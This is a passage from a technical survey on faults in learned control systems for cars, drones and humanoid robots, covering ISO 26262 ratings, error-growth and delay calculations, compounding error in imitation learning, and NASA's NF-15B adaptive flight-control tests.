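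A functional insufficiency is a wrong output that a network produces while running exactly as built, because its training did not cover the case. A network that was never trained on overturned lorries may classify the roof of one as open road, even though the computer makes no calculation error. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a development fault that stayed dormant until the lorry appeared.

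ISO 26262 is poorly suited to cases where nothing has broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers them as "safety of the intended functionality". The US road-safety agency NHTSA applied a preliminary version of that standard to automated lane changing and lane centering on motorways. It looked for triggering events, which are conditions on the road that expose an insufficiency.

An output can be correct but arrive too late. The test vehicle of Wan and colleagues took 164 milliseconds on average to turn sensor data into a command, and at its typical speed of 5.6 metres per second it travelled 0.9 metres in that time. Each further 100 milliseconds of delay adds 0.56 metres. A component can also stop producing outputs. The actuator then often keeps carrying out the last command, so a correct command becomes wrong as the situation changes.

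A component with a wrong specification does what its developers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. A planner whose cost function counts only travel time and collisions may pass ten centimetres from a cyclist. Avižienis and colleagues point out that people may recognise such failures only after seeing the consequences, and may disagree about whether a failure occurred. Learned components are especially prone to this fault because much of their specification is a reward or a set of recorded examples.

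The four kinds differ in how long they last and in whether a second computer running the same program would reveal them:

| Kind of fault | Usual duration | Would a second, identical computer reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | One output if it hits a calculation, until reloading if it hits a stored weight | Yes, the two outputs differ |
| Functional insufficiency | As long as the triggering situation lasts | No, both computers make the same error |
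| Late output | One missed deadline, or as long as an overload lasts | Only if the delay affects one of them |
| Wrong specification | Until the developers correct it | No |

How long an error lasts matters as much as its cause. A controller that updates its output every 10 milliseconds soon overwrites the effect of a single bit flip. But if its network misreads the road markings, it may produce the same wrong output a hundred times in a row, so the error lasts a second.

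### Measures of consequence

ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event, meaning a malfunction combined with a driving situation, on three scales. Severity describes the injuries, exposure how often the situation occurs, and controllability whether people can still prevent the harm. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a handbook from the vendor Ansys, defines controllability as avoidance of harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved".

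| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost inconceivable | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of driving time | Under 90% avoid it |
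| 4 | — | Over 10% of driving time | — |

The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how strict the development process must be. The standard lists every combination in a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. When no class is 0, a total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

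A lasting steering error at motorway speed would plausibly rate 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL D. A wrong route that only delays the passengers rates 0 for severity and receives no ASIL. Controllability depends on somebody being there to react, so for a car without a driver, engineers would normally have to assume the worst class unless other road users can avoid the harm.

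These ratings contain no times. The standard therefore adds the fault-tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) quotes as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. A safety mechanism has to detect the fault and react to it within that interval:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

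If a steering fault becomes hazardous after 800 milliseconds and the car needs 300 to activate a backup, 500 remain to detect the fault. Engineers can usually record when a fault occurred, but they rely on judgement to decide when the hazardous event began. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that the standard requires engineers to divide up the interval but offers very little guidance on how.

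The definition suits hardware better than networks. A network's functional insufficiency has existed since training, perhaps for years, so an interval counted from the fault would be meaningless. Time to harm is more useful because it runs from the wrong output to an unsafe state if nothing intervenes.

Time to harm matters relative to hold time, which is how long an output stays in force before the component replaces it. If the hold time is much shorter than the time to harm, the component has many chances to correct itself. If it is longer, harm can occur before the next output, and only another component can prevent it.

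An effect is reversible if later correct outputs can undo it. A car that has drifted 12 centimetres can steer back, but a robot cannot undo a fall down a staircase. Many effects are reversible only up to a deadline, which can come well before any visible harm.

Detectability is whether the machine's own measurements reveal the error. A steering error soon shows up as a deviation from the planned path. A wrong route produces no such signal, because the car follows it correctly. Detection can also fail by raising a false alarm that stops a machine that was working properly.

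The last measure is how far a fault spreads across a fleet. ISO 26262 describes failures as dependent when their joint probability is not simply the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose that each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a certain hardware fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that two particular cars both have one on the same day is 1 in 100 million. If instead all the cars run the same network and the first snowfall in a city triggers an error in one, the others are likely to make the same error. A corrected network also reaches the whole fleet at once, which partly offsets this risk.

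### How an error grows

The simplest model of growth follows one deviation x, such as the distance from a path or an angle of lean:

dx/dt = a·x + b·e

Here e is a constant error in the command, b is how strongly the command acts on x, and a is the rate at which a deviation feeds on itself. Suppose that x starts at zero and the error lasts for a time T. Multiplying the equation by exp(−a·t) and collecting the terms in x gives

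d/dt [x·exp(−a·t)] = b·e·exp(−a·t)

Integrating both sides from 0 to T, and then multiplying by exp(a·T), gives

x(T) = (b·e/a)·(exp(a·T) − 1)

For a above 0, the deviation grows exponentially. For a below 0, it levels off at b·e/|a|. As a approaches 0, the formula becomes x(T) = b·e·T, which is growth at a steady rate. The table gives x for b·e = 1 unit per second:

| Duration of the error | a = 3 per second | a = 0 | a = −3 per second |
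|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 s | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| 1 s | 6.4 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 3 s | 2,701 | 3.0 | 0.33 |

The value of a makes almost no difference to the deviation when an error lasts a hundredth of a second, but after three seconds it makes a difference of nearly four orders of magnitude. Once the error stops, the remaining deviation keeps growing if a is positive, stays constant if a is zero, and fades if a is negative.

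The formula also gives the time to harm. If the machine becomes unsafe at a deviation X, it reaches that point after

T = (1/a)·ln(1 + a·X/(b·e))

At a = 0, halving the error doubles the available time. When a is positive, halving the error adds at most (ln 2)/a, which is 0.23 seconds at a = 3. Better training that halves a network's errors therefore adds very little time on an unstable machine. When a is negative, a small enough error never reaches X.

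The delay formula from Matni and colleagues follows the same curve in discrete steps, since 1 + a + … + a^(T−1) equals (a^T − 1)/(a − 1). In their notation, a is a factor per step, so the boundary between growth and decay is at 1 instead of 0.

The value of a depends on both the machine and whatever feedback is working. For an aircraft or a standing robot, a may be positive without control and negative with it. Every level above the stabilising controller then works with a machine whose deviations fade. If that controller fails, a becomes positive again and deviations grow.

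Feedback does not remove every error. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses a common arrangement in which a network sets position targets and the spring-and-damper rule moves the joint toward them. Each target stays fixed until the next one arrives, so a matrix version of the growth formula describes its effect. For one joint with inertia m, the deviation x obeys

m·ẍ = −K_P·x − K_D·ẋ + K_P·e

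If the network's error e is constant, the feedback drives the joint to the wrong target, and the joint comes to rest at x = e for any stable choice of K_P and K_D. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel. Seo finds that the variance of the joint's position is then proportional to K_P/K_D, so it increases with stiffness (K_P) and decreases with damping (K_D).

Soft, well-damped settings can make the expert's commands harder for a network to predict, yet robots with such settings may succeed more often. Seo's bound on the probability of failure depends on the prediction error multiplied by the amplification in the control loop, so the design with the lower training error can be the one that fails more often.

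Cancellation also matters without feedback (a = 0). A hundred equal errors then add up to a hundred times one error, while a hundred independent ones partly cancel and typically add up to about ten times one error. Bit flips in separate calculations are close to independent, unlike the errors a network makes when it misjudges one scene.

Late outputs weaken the correction that limits growth. Suppose a controller opposes the deviation in proportion to its size, but acts on a value τ seconds old. If the growth rate a is positive, the controller can stabilise the machine only when a·τ is less than 1. At a = 3.3 per second, the delay must stay below 0.3 seconds. With a longer delay, no strength of correction works, because a weak correction cannot stop the growth and a strong one causes growing swings.

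### A biped that stops balancing

A standing two-legged robot behaves roughly like a stick balanced on its end. Let its mass be h = 0.9 metres above the ankles, and let θ be its lean from the vertical. Without any correction, gravity increases the lean according to

θ̈ = (g/h)·θ

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. This uses the approximation sin θ ≈ θ, which is off by only 2% at 20 degrees. If the robot starts at rest with a lean θ₀, the solution is

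θ(t) = θ₀·cosh(λ·t), with λ = √(g/h) ≈ 3.3 per second

A lean has both an angle and a speed, so the solution combines two exponentials, one growing and one shrinking. The function cosh is their average. After about half a second the shrinking part is negligible, and the lean grows as in the simpler formula with a = 3.3.

The robot, starting from a lean of 1 degree, reaches 2 degrees after 0.4 seconds, 10 degrees after 0.9 and 20 degrees after 1.1, so the last 10 degrees take only 0.2 seconds. Starting from half a degree delays reaching 20 degrees by 0.2 seconds, and starting from a tenth of a degree delays it by 0.7.

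The robot loses its easiest way of recovering much earlier. By pushing with its feet, it can shift its support forward only as far as its toes. It can stop the fall without taking a step only while

h·(θ + θ̇/λ) < distance from ankle to toes

For an initial lean of 1 degree, the left side starts at 1.6 centimetres and grows as exp(3.3·t). It reaches the limit of 12 centimetres, the distance from ankle to toes, after about 0.6 seconds. The robot is then leaning by less than 4 degrees and may still look steady, but it will fall unless it takes a step.

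One wrong motor command does far less. If the ankles of an upright 60-kilogram robot apply 100 newton-metres in the wrong direction for 5 milliseconds, the robot starts to lean at about 0.6 degrees per second. Without correction, it would take 1.6 seconds to reach 20 degrees, while a controller running 1,000 times a second would issue 1,600 commands. A balance controller is therefore dangerous mainly when it stops or repeats the same error.

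### A car with a lasting steering error

The steering angle of a car determines how fast it turns. For a small angle δ, speed v and wheelbase L (the distance between the axles), the heading ψ changes at a rate of

dψ/dt = v·δ/L

This is the case a = 0, because the car does not return to its old heading when the wheels straighten. Take a speed of 30 metres per second, a wheelbase of 2.9 metres and a lasting error of 0.5 degrees at the front wheels. The heading then turns by 5.2 degrees per second. The sideways distance y builds up from the heading, so it grows with the square of time:

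y = ½·(v²·δ/L)·t² ≈ 1.35·t² metres

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.9 metres on each side. The error uses up that margin in about 0.8 seconds, or in 2.4 seconds at 10 metres per second. The calculation leaves out the sideways slip of the tyres, which makes most cars turn less at high speed than the geometry predicts. If a car turns half as much at the higher speed, the margin lasts about 1.15 seconds.

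A single bad command lasting 10 milliseconds turns the car by 0.05 degrees. The car then drifts sideways at less than 3 centimetres per second and would take about half a minute to reach the lane line. Path tracking would normally correct the heading long before that.

Even the lasting error need not lead to a failure if its source is outside the tracking controller. Suppose a bent linkage holds the wheels 0.5 degrees away from the requested angle, while the Stanley controller described earlier measures the car's position correctly. The car drifts until the controller's correction cancels the offset, which happens when k·y/v equals tan 0.5°. With k = 1 per second, the drift levels off with the car 26 centimetres from the middle of its lane, instead of growing steadily.

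The 0.8-second figure therefore applies when feedback does not respond to the growing deviation, for example because the controller has frozen or because a path-tracking network repeats its error in every output. A controller that holds each command for 10 milliseconds produces about 80 commands in that time, and any correct ones would slow the drift.

A wrong route has a much longer hold time and usually a longer time to harm. A car that follows one for five minutes at 50 km/h travels 4.2 kilometres in the wrong direction, but it can stay in the middle of its lane. The growth formula applies with a = 0. In many cases the only result is a detour, and whether anything worse follows depends on where the route leads. The lower-level controllers will not correct the route, because they are designed to follow it.

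### Compounding error in imitation learning

The growth formula assumes that an error e comes from outside, but with a learned policy, a deviation can cause the next error. In imitation learning, a network trains on recorded states and the actions an expert took in them. Once the network controls the machine, a small error can lead to a state the expert never visited. The network has no example for that state, so its next error may be larger.

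Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the cost grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²·ε

where J is the total cost over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, π is the network's policy and π* the expert's. The network chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits.

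The square comes from counting the steps after the first mistake. The probability that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most about ε. In the worst case, the network never returns to familiar states, and every remaining step is wrong. Summing over the steps where the first mistake could happen gives ε·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly ε·T²/2. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is about 5 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. Ross and colleagues note that the total error does grow quadratically in some problems.

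Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains the network on states that it reaches itself. The network drives, an expert labels each state with the correct action, and the network trains again on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra error grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from a mistake with limited further error. The researchers tested the method on steering in a kart-racing game, among other tasks. Reinforcement learning has the same advantage, because the network trains in states that its own actions produce. The problem therefore mainly affects networks that learn from recordings, such as those in many trajectory planners for cars and many robot arms.

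The quadratic bound treats an action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between turning left and right. A steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially in such cases.

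The theorem covers simple imitators. These respond only to the present state, their output changes smoothly with that state, and any randomness in it is the same everywhere. For some machines, every method that trains a simple imitator from expert recordings alone has an error in operation of at least

C·min(1.05^H·ε, 1/(M·L²))

Here ε is the error achievable on the expert's own data, H is the number of steps and C is a constant. L limits how steeply the imitator's output may change, and M limits how sharply it may bend. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200, and growth continues until the second term caps it.

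These machines are stable, meaning their deviations fade both with no control and under the expert's control. The proof uses two machines that each move in two directions, and the recordings show the expert handling only one direction. The machines need opposite corrections in the other direction, but their recordings look identical. On one machine, copying the expert in the recorded direction cancels the coupling between directions that keeps the machine stable without control.

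The imitator must then apply a single correction, a, in the direction missing from its training data. At one setting of the construction, a deviation in that direction is multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a on the first machine and by −0.875 + a on the second. The first expert uses a = −1.5 and the second uses a = 0.875, which removes the deviation in one step on their own machines. On the other machine, either correction multiplies the deviation's size by 2.375 at each step. Even with the best compromise, a = −0.3125, the deviation grows by a factor of about 1.19 per step on both machines.

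Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated such a machine. As training went on, the network's error on held-out expert data fell while its deviation in operation rose. Random commands did better than any of the learned policies, because they left the machine's natural stability intact. The theorem's result is worse for machines that can be unstable without control, where the error can grow as 2^H·ε, up to a cap, for every method that learns only from the expert's recordings.

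Both results describe the worst machine in a family, so they do not predict how a typical robot will behave. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert can recover from disturbances.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that developers already use. In action chunking, the network predicts a series of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before the network receives new measurements. If the machine is stable by itself, long enough chunks keep deviations from growing exponentially, because the network has fewer chances to react badly to them. If the machine is unstable, developers need to add noise to the expert's actions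 during recording so that the data include recoveries.

The right remedy depends on the control level. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a network sends target positions to a robot arm, a fast tracking controller makes the system the network commands stable. No such controller stabilizes a standing biped when a network commands its joint torques. Chunking lengthens the hold time, which, according to the growth formula, is tolerable when a is negative but dangerous when a is positive.

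Researchers still dispute how much compounding error matters in practice. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether compounding error explains the success of chunking in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, they trained networks on demonstrations from a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the network could also observe. With 100 demonstrations, the robot did best when it carried out four actions in a row before using new measurements, as the compounding explanation predicts, but with 200 or more, it did best when it used new measurements at every step.

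Human demonstrations gave a different result. People pause, repeat an alignment or follow a plan that two camera frames do not show. Networks that received only two frames could not determine how long a pause had lasted, and some robots hovered over a table leg without ever picking it up. Longer chunks helped by committing the robot to one movement. Three rounds of DAgger-style expert corrections did not stop the hovering, but a longer history of frames reduced the need for long chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from a script that imitated these habits, the best network with a long history succeeded in 93.2% of runs, and the best with two frames in 90.6%.

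Zhang and colleagues had found that chunking helped on another task even when the expert had no hidden history. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to the small training set or to an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. Their direct test of compounding error covers a single simulated task, so its result may not hold for faster or less stable machines. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends diagnosing failed imitation by checking data coverage, history and chunk lengths, and differences between training and use, because low error on recorded actions does not guarantee success in operation.

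## Faults in motor control and path tracking

Motor control and path tracking have the shortest hold times of the five levels, so a single wrong output usually lasts only a few milliseconds. Harm at these levels more often comes from late commands, differences between the real machine and the simulated one the network trained on, or the same error repeated many times in a row.

### How much delay a loop can bear

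A correction that arrives late acts on a deviation that has since changed. If a machine is swaying from side to side, a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the direction of the sway and makes it larger. Two numbers describe how close a control loop is to this point. The crossover frequency ω_c is the frequency at which a sway that has passed once around the loop returns at its original size. The phase margin φ is the additional lag that the loop can bear at that frequency before its corrections fall half a cycle behind. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ω_c·τ, so the loop stays stable while

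τ < φ / ω_c

with φ in radians. A phase margin of 45° is 0.785 radians. At a crossover frequency of 20 radians per second, or about three sways a second, the loop can bear a delay of 39 milliseconds. That equals 39 ticks of a controller running 1,000 times a second.

The limit applies to a delay that affects every command. If the controller misses 39 ticks once and then resumes, the loop stays stable, and the growth formula gives the deviation that builds up during the gap.

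In path tracking, the delay a car can tolerate depends on its speed. For the Stanley steering rule with k = 1 per second and a car with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres, steering geometry alone gives a crossover frequency of 4.5 radians per second at 10 metres per second and 11.4 at 30, with phase margins of 80° and 85°. The car can therefore tolerate a delay of about 310 milliseconds at the lower speed and 130 at the higher one. With the 164-millisecond delay of Wan and colleagues' test vehicle, this steering rule would work at 10 metres per second, but at 30 the car would weave more and more widely. Tyre slip and steering-motor lag would usually lower both limits.

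### Mismatch between simulation and hardware

A network that trains in a simulator without realistic delays can learn corrections that are too sharp for the real machine. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which describes a system for training and flying four-rotor drones, identifies the motors and the communication between components as the main sources of delay. When the simulator leaves out the communication delay, the real drone often oscillates rapidly or loses control. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) also warns of growing oscillations, so its training includes delays measured on the real drone.

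Motors lag because they need time to change speed. A motor's time constant is the time it takes to complete 63% of a commanded change, which is 35 milliseconds in *E2E-Fly*. At 20 radians per second, the lag is arctan(20 × 0.035), or 35°, which is most of a 45° margin. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives a time constant of about 0.15 seconds for palm-sized drones, which raises the lag to 72°. A slow motor also weakens fast corrections, which restores part of the margin. According to this review, policies trained without the motor lag oscillate catastrophically in flight. One remedy is to train the network to output the command that an expert controller would give several steps later, which compensates for the delay.

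Other mismatches have milder effects. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a network commanded a drone's motors directly. The drone's position and speed stayed close to the simulation, while the motor commands differed more, probably because the simulator used inaccurate time constants. The networks in *Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025) issued thrust commands 250 times a second and flew a real drone stably, despite a mismatch that may have come from uneven weight or differences between motors. In both cases, the networks received fresh measurements of the drone's motion, so they could correct for the effects of the mismatch.

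In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably a Unitree G1 humanoid robot could stand up after a fall. They compared their network, FIRM, with an earlier one, HoST, and with the manufacturer's controller, which plays back a fixed joint movement.

| Controller | Simulation, flat ground | Real robot, flat mat | Real robot, slippery plastic |
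|---|---|---|---|
| HoST (learned) | 99.4% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| FIRM (learned) | 96.3% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Manufacturer's (hand-coded) | — | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

On the real robot, HoST often crossed the legs, and the robot fell again soon after standing up. Xu and colleagues re-implemented HoST from its published code, so its original developers might have got better results. Even so, the simulated scores on flat ground did not indicate which network would fail on hardware.

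Networks can also produce poor outputs when conditions fall outside the range they trained on. A spring-and-damper rule's command always grows in proportion to the deviation, but a network's response to unfamiliar inputs is not constrained in this way. Many policies also receive their own previous command as an input, so an extreme output makes the next input unfamiliar too. FIRM's training varied the robot's load by only 1 kilogram. In simulation, the robot stood up in 76% of trials with a 10-kilogram load and in 21% with 20 kilograms, though part of that decline is because heavier loads take more strength to lift. FIRM succeeded in 93% of trials on the uneven terrain used in training and in 56% on wave-shaped terrain absent from training.

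Developers can vary the simulator more widely to cover such cases, but too much variation makes training harder and the resulting policy less precise.

### Single wrong outputs and lasting biases

Motor lag makes delays worse, but it also protects the machine from brief errors. Suppose a network that runs 250 times a second sends one wrong command to a motor with a time constant of 35 milliseconds. When the next command arrives 4 milliseconds later, the motor has completed 1 − exp(−4/35), or 11%, of the wrong change. A motor with a time constant of 150 milliseconds has completed less than 3%. Later commands can then correct the small motion that results.

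If the network repeats the error, the motor reaches the full wrong value within a few time constants. Whether feedback can remove such a bias depends on its source. If one motor is weak, the integral term of a PID controller grows until it compensates for the weakness. But if a network is the motors' only controller and its estimate of the machine's lean is wrong in the same way at every tick, no other component corrects the error.

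### NASA's F-15 flights

NASA tested a network in the flight controls of a heavily modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller flew the aircraft using a simplified model of its motion and PID corrections. The network added a further command,

U = Wᵀ·B

where B is a list of inputs, such as measured motion and pilot commands, and W holds the weights. It was much simpler than the networks in today's robots, with a single weighted sum for each axis. But it kept learning in flight, updating its weights 80 times a second whenever the aircraft responded differently from a reference model. The purpose was to help pilots control a damaged aircraft.

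Engineers simulated one kind of damage by changing the response of the canards, two small wings near the nose, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports the phase margins and crossover frequencies measured in flight. The delay formula converts them into the extra delay that the pitch loop could have borne:

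| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° at 3.47 rad/s: 238 ms | 47.1° at 3.94 rad/s: 209 ms |
| −1.0 | 41.3° at 2.99 rad/s: 241 ms | 47.3° at 4.05 rad/s: 204 ms |
| −1.25 | 27.6° at 2.28 rad/s: 211 ms | 41.3° at 3.30 rad/s: 218 ms |
| −1.5 | 17.4° at 1.98 rad/s: 153 ms | 46.3° at 3.91 rad/s: 207 ms |

The network restored most of the lost margin when damage was severe, but when damage was mild it reduced the tolerable delay, because it made the loop faster without adding much phase margin. These figures are for constant weights, although the weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred. When the pilot repeated one test manoeuvre at −1.5, a weight reached its limit and the aircraft became prone to resonance at about 15 radians per second.

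The results were worse when engineers locked one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights in which two pilots held formation with another aircraft. The network generally improved the pitch response, but one pilot's corrections fell out of step with the aircraft and caused it to roll from side to side. He rated the roll control 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) in two of his three tests with the network on.

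Analysis pointed to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch control as the cause of the roll oscillation. A second weight could have offset the effect, but it did not change because the errors during the oscillation fell inside the network's dead zone, a range of errors too small to trigger adaptation. The engineers had set the dead zone to stop the network from adapting to a healthy aircraft.

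Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, identify another cause in the learning process. The network ran on a separate computer, and exchanging data with the flight computer took four or five steps of 12.5 milliseconds each. After each pilot command, this delay left a tracking error that the network could not remove. The error made one weight grow, which made the corrections sharper until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillation caused more error, which made the weight grow faster, and the oscillation could continue after the pilot stopped moving the stick.

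The engineers removed the input responsible for this cycle, slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and made the weights decay over time. For precise formation flying with a locked stabilator, the average pilot rating, where lower is better, was 4 without a network, 5 with the first version and 3 with the redesign. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. Recorded roll errors also fell. In one type of turn, the largest was about 14 degrees per second without the network and 7 with the redesign.

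The network ran on a single processor with no duplicate to check it, so engineers planned for a "hardover", a command that jumps to an extreme value and stays there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, compares two safeguards in simulation. The first switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded a fixed limit, such as a maximum acceleration. During a pitch-up hardover, this safeguard triggered at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. During a roll hardover, it never triggered because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit.

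The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which checked the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond:

1. The limiter kept a window around the command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move.
2. The window drifted slowly toward the current command. If the command kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge, and the limiter held it there and stopped the network from learning.
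3. If the command stayed at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter switched the network off and left the conventional controller in charge.

With this limiter, the pitch-up hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulated case, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of its design limit without the limiter and stayed below 80% with it. The limiter was sometimes too strict, and with the most severe damage it could switch the network off almost as soon as it engaged. According to Bosworth's project slides, the only safety disengagements in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The evidence that the limiter contains a hardover therefore comes from simulation.

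### Bounded corrections and whole controllers

A short calculation shows how much a limit on the network's output can achieve. Let a deviation x grow at rate a, and let a classical controller oppose it with strength k, while a network adds a correction Δ of at most b:

dx/dt = a·x − k·x + Δ, with |Δ| ≤ b

If k is greater than a, no network, however faulty, can hold the deviation above b/(k − a). With a = 3 per second, k = 8 per second and b = 0.5 metres per second, this limit is 10 centimetres. If the network is the whole controller, there is no k·x term, and a command stuck at its extreme makes the deviation grow exponentially until another component takes over.

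A limit on the weights gives weaker protection than a limit on the output. Suppose a deviation grows at rate a without control, the conventional controller reduces it at rate k, and the network's correction can reach w times the deviation. In the worst case, the deviation then changes at a rate of a − k + w times its size. If w exceeds k − a, even a tiny deviation can grow without bound. The F-15 had limits on both the weights and the command, and its roll oscillation occurred while the weights were within their limits.

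The calculation assumes that the classical controller can stabilise the machine alone and that its actuators have enough reserve strength. Bounds can also stop a network from helping. In the formation flights, a pitch weight often reached its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher limit might have improved control.

The spring-and-damper rule beneath many humanoid networks smooths the motion, but it does not bound corrections as the F-15 system did. It moves the joints toward whatever targets it receives, including ones that tip the robot over. The PX4 network has no conventional controller beneath it. The conventional controllers are in a separate flight mode, which can take over for take-off and landing or when needed. During a fault, the switch would have to happen while the drone still had enough height to recover.

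### Machines with no immediate safe state

NASA could switch its network off because the conventional controller could still fly the aircraft. A car has a simpler option, which is to brake, because it stays upright without any control. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it stops from 30 metres per second in under 4 seconds, over about 56 metres. It still needs steering while it slows, and a stationary car in a motorway lane is hardly safe, but the longer the car brakes before a crash, the less severe the crash is.

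Stopping the motors does not make a flying drone safe. If they stop 10 metres above the ground, the drone hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. Hovering is not a dependable safe state either, because it relies on the same motor control that may have failed.

A walking biped cannot simply stop either. The robot in the earlier balance calculation can stop without a step only while h·(θ + θ̇/λ) is less than the 12 centimetres from ankle to toes. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, with the mass directly above the ankle, this quantity is 1/3.3 metres, or about 30 centimetres, so the robot has to place its other foot about that far ahead to stop. Even in this favourable position, it can stop on one foot only below about 0.4 metres per second.

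Cutting the power makes a robot's fall worse. In simulation, Xu and colleagues found that a robot with limp joints suffered higher accelerations and joint forces than one that controlled its fall. A short interruption does not always cause a fall. In one demonstration, their real robot kept its balance after half a second without motor torque.

Some researchers therefore design controllers for the fall itself. In *SafeFall* (2025), a predictor monitors the robot while its normal controller runs, and a protective policy takes over only when a fall is unavoidable. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) addresses the emergency stop button with a learned estimator that predicts whether the robot can stop safely from its present state. If it cannot, the robot switches to a damping policy.

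In 2025, a humanoid study group at the engineering association IEEE found that most robot standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. ISO's safety standard for industrial robots that actively balance is still a committee draft.

### Falls and recoveries

Learned controllers have recovered from disturbances that made classical ones fail. This is the strongest argument for using a network at the lowest level of a machine with no safe state, where it may seem too risky because it is hard to inspect. ANYmal's learned controller climbed steps under a load that made the classical one fail, and Song and colleagues' network completed more real drone runs than either classical controller. The F-15 network restored most of the stability lost to severe canard damage.

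Some networks did worse than the alternative. Xu and colleagues' robot stood up far more reliably with the manufacturer's hand-coded movement than with the HoST network. When a stabilator locked, pilots rated the F-15 worse with the first network than with no network.

For humanoids that keep their balance under attack, the evidence is recent and still thin. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoco*, trained one network to walk, run and get up, and tested it on Tiangong 3.0, a humanoid weighing 64.5 kilograms. The robot moved outdoors for about ten minutes in total without falling. By the usual statistical bound, a record that short is compatible with a fall every three or four minutes. The researchers also kicked the robot:

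| Activity | Kicks | No fall | Fell and got up | Hardware protection stopped the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 47 | 5 | 34 | 8 |
| Walking | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Running | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The robot got up after all 38 falls in which the network remained in control. In a sample of 30 falls from standing, it took 2.6 seconds on average to get up. The researchers did not measure the force of the kicks, so the results do not show whether the robot is steadier when walking than when standing. They also did not kick a robot running a classical controller, so the results do not show whether the network recovers better than a classical controller would.

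Getting up after a fall protects the robot's mission more than the people around it. In the same sample, the robot hit the ground about a second after the kick, and recovering afterwards would not help a person standing where it fell.

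## Faults in perception

A wrong perception estimate can do harm only through a decision that uses it, because perception does not control the machine directly. How much harm results depends on which control level receives the estimate and what the machine is doing at the time.

### One missed van at three levels

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a van that has broken down in its lane, and perception fails to detect the van. Route planning uses a street map, so it chooses the same roads whether or not perception detects the van.

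Trajectory planning needs the van's position to steer the car around it. If both vehicles are 1.8 metres wide and the car should leave half a metre of space between them, it has to move 2.3 metres sideways. Moving a distance y in a time T at constant acceleration requires an acceleration of 2y/T². If perception detects the van at 60 metres and the car needs 0.3 seconds to respond, the required acceleration is 0.3 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly feel. If perception detects the van only at 25 metres, the required acceleration rises to 2.0 metres per second squared, and the car swerves.

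Emergency braking depends on the same report. To stop from a speed v within a distance R, after a response time t, the car has to brake at

a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

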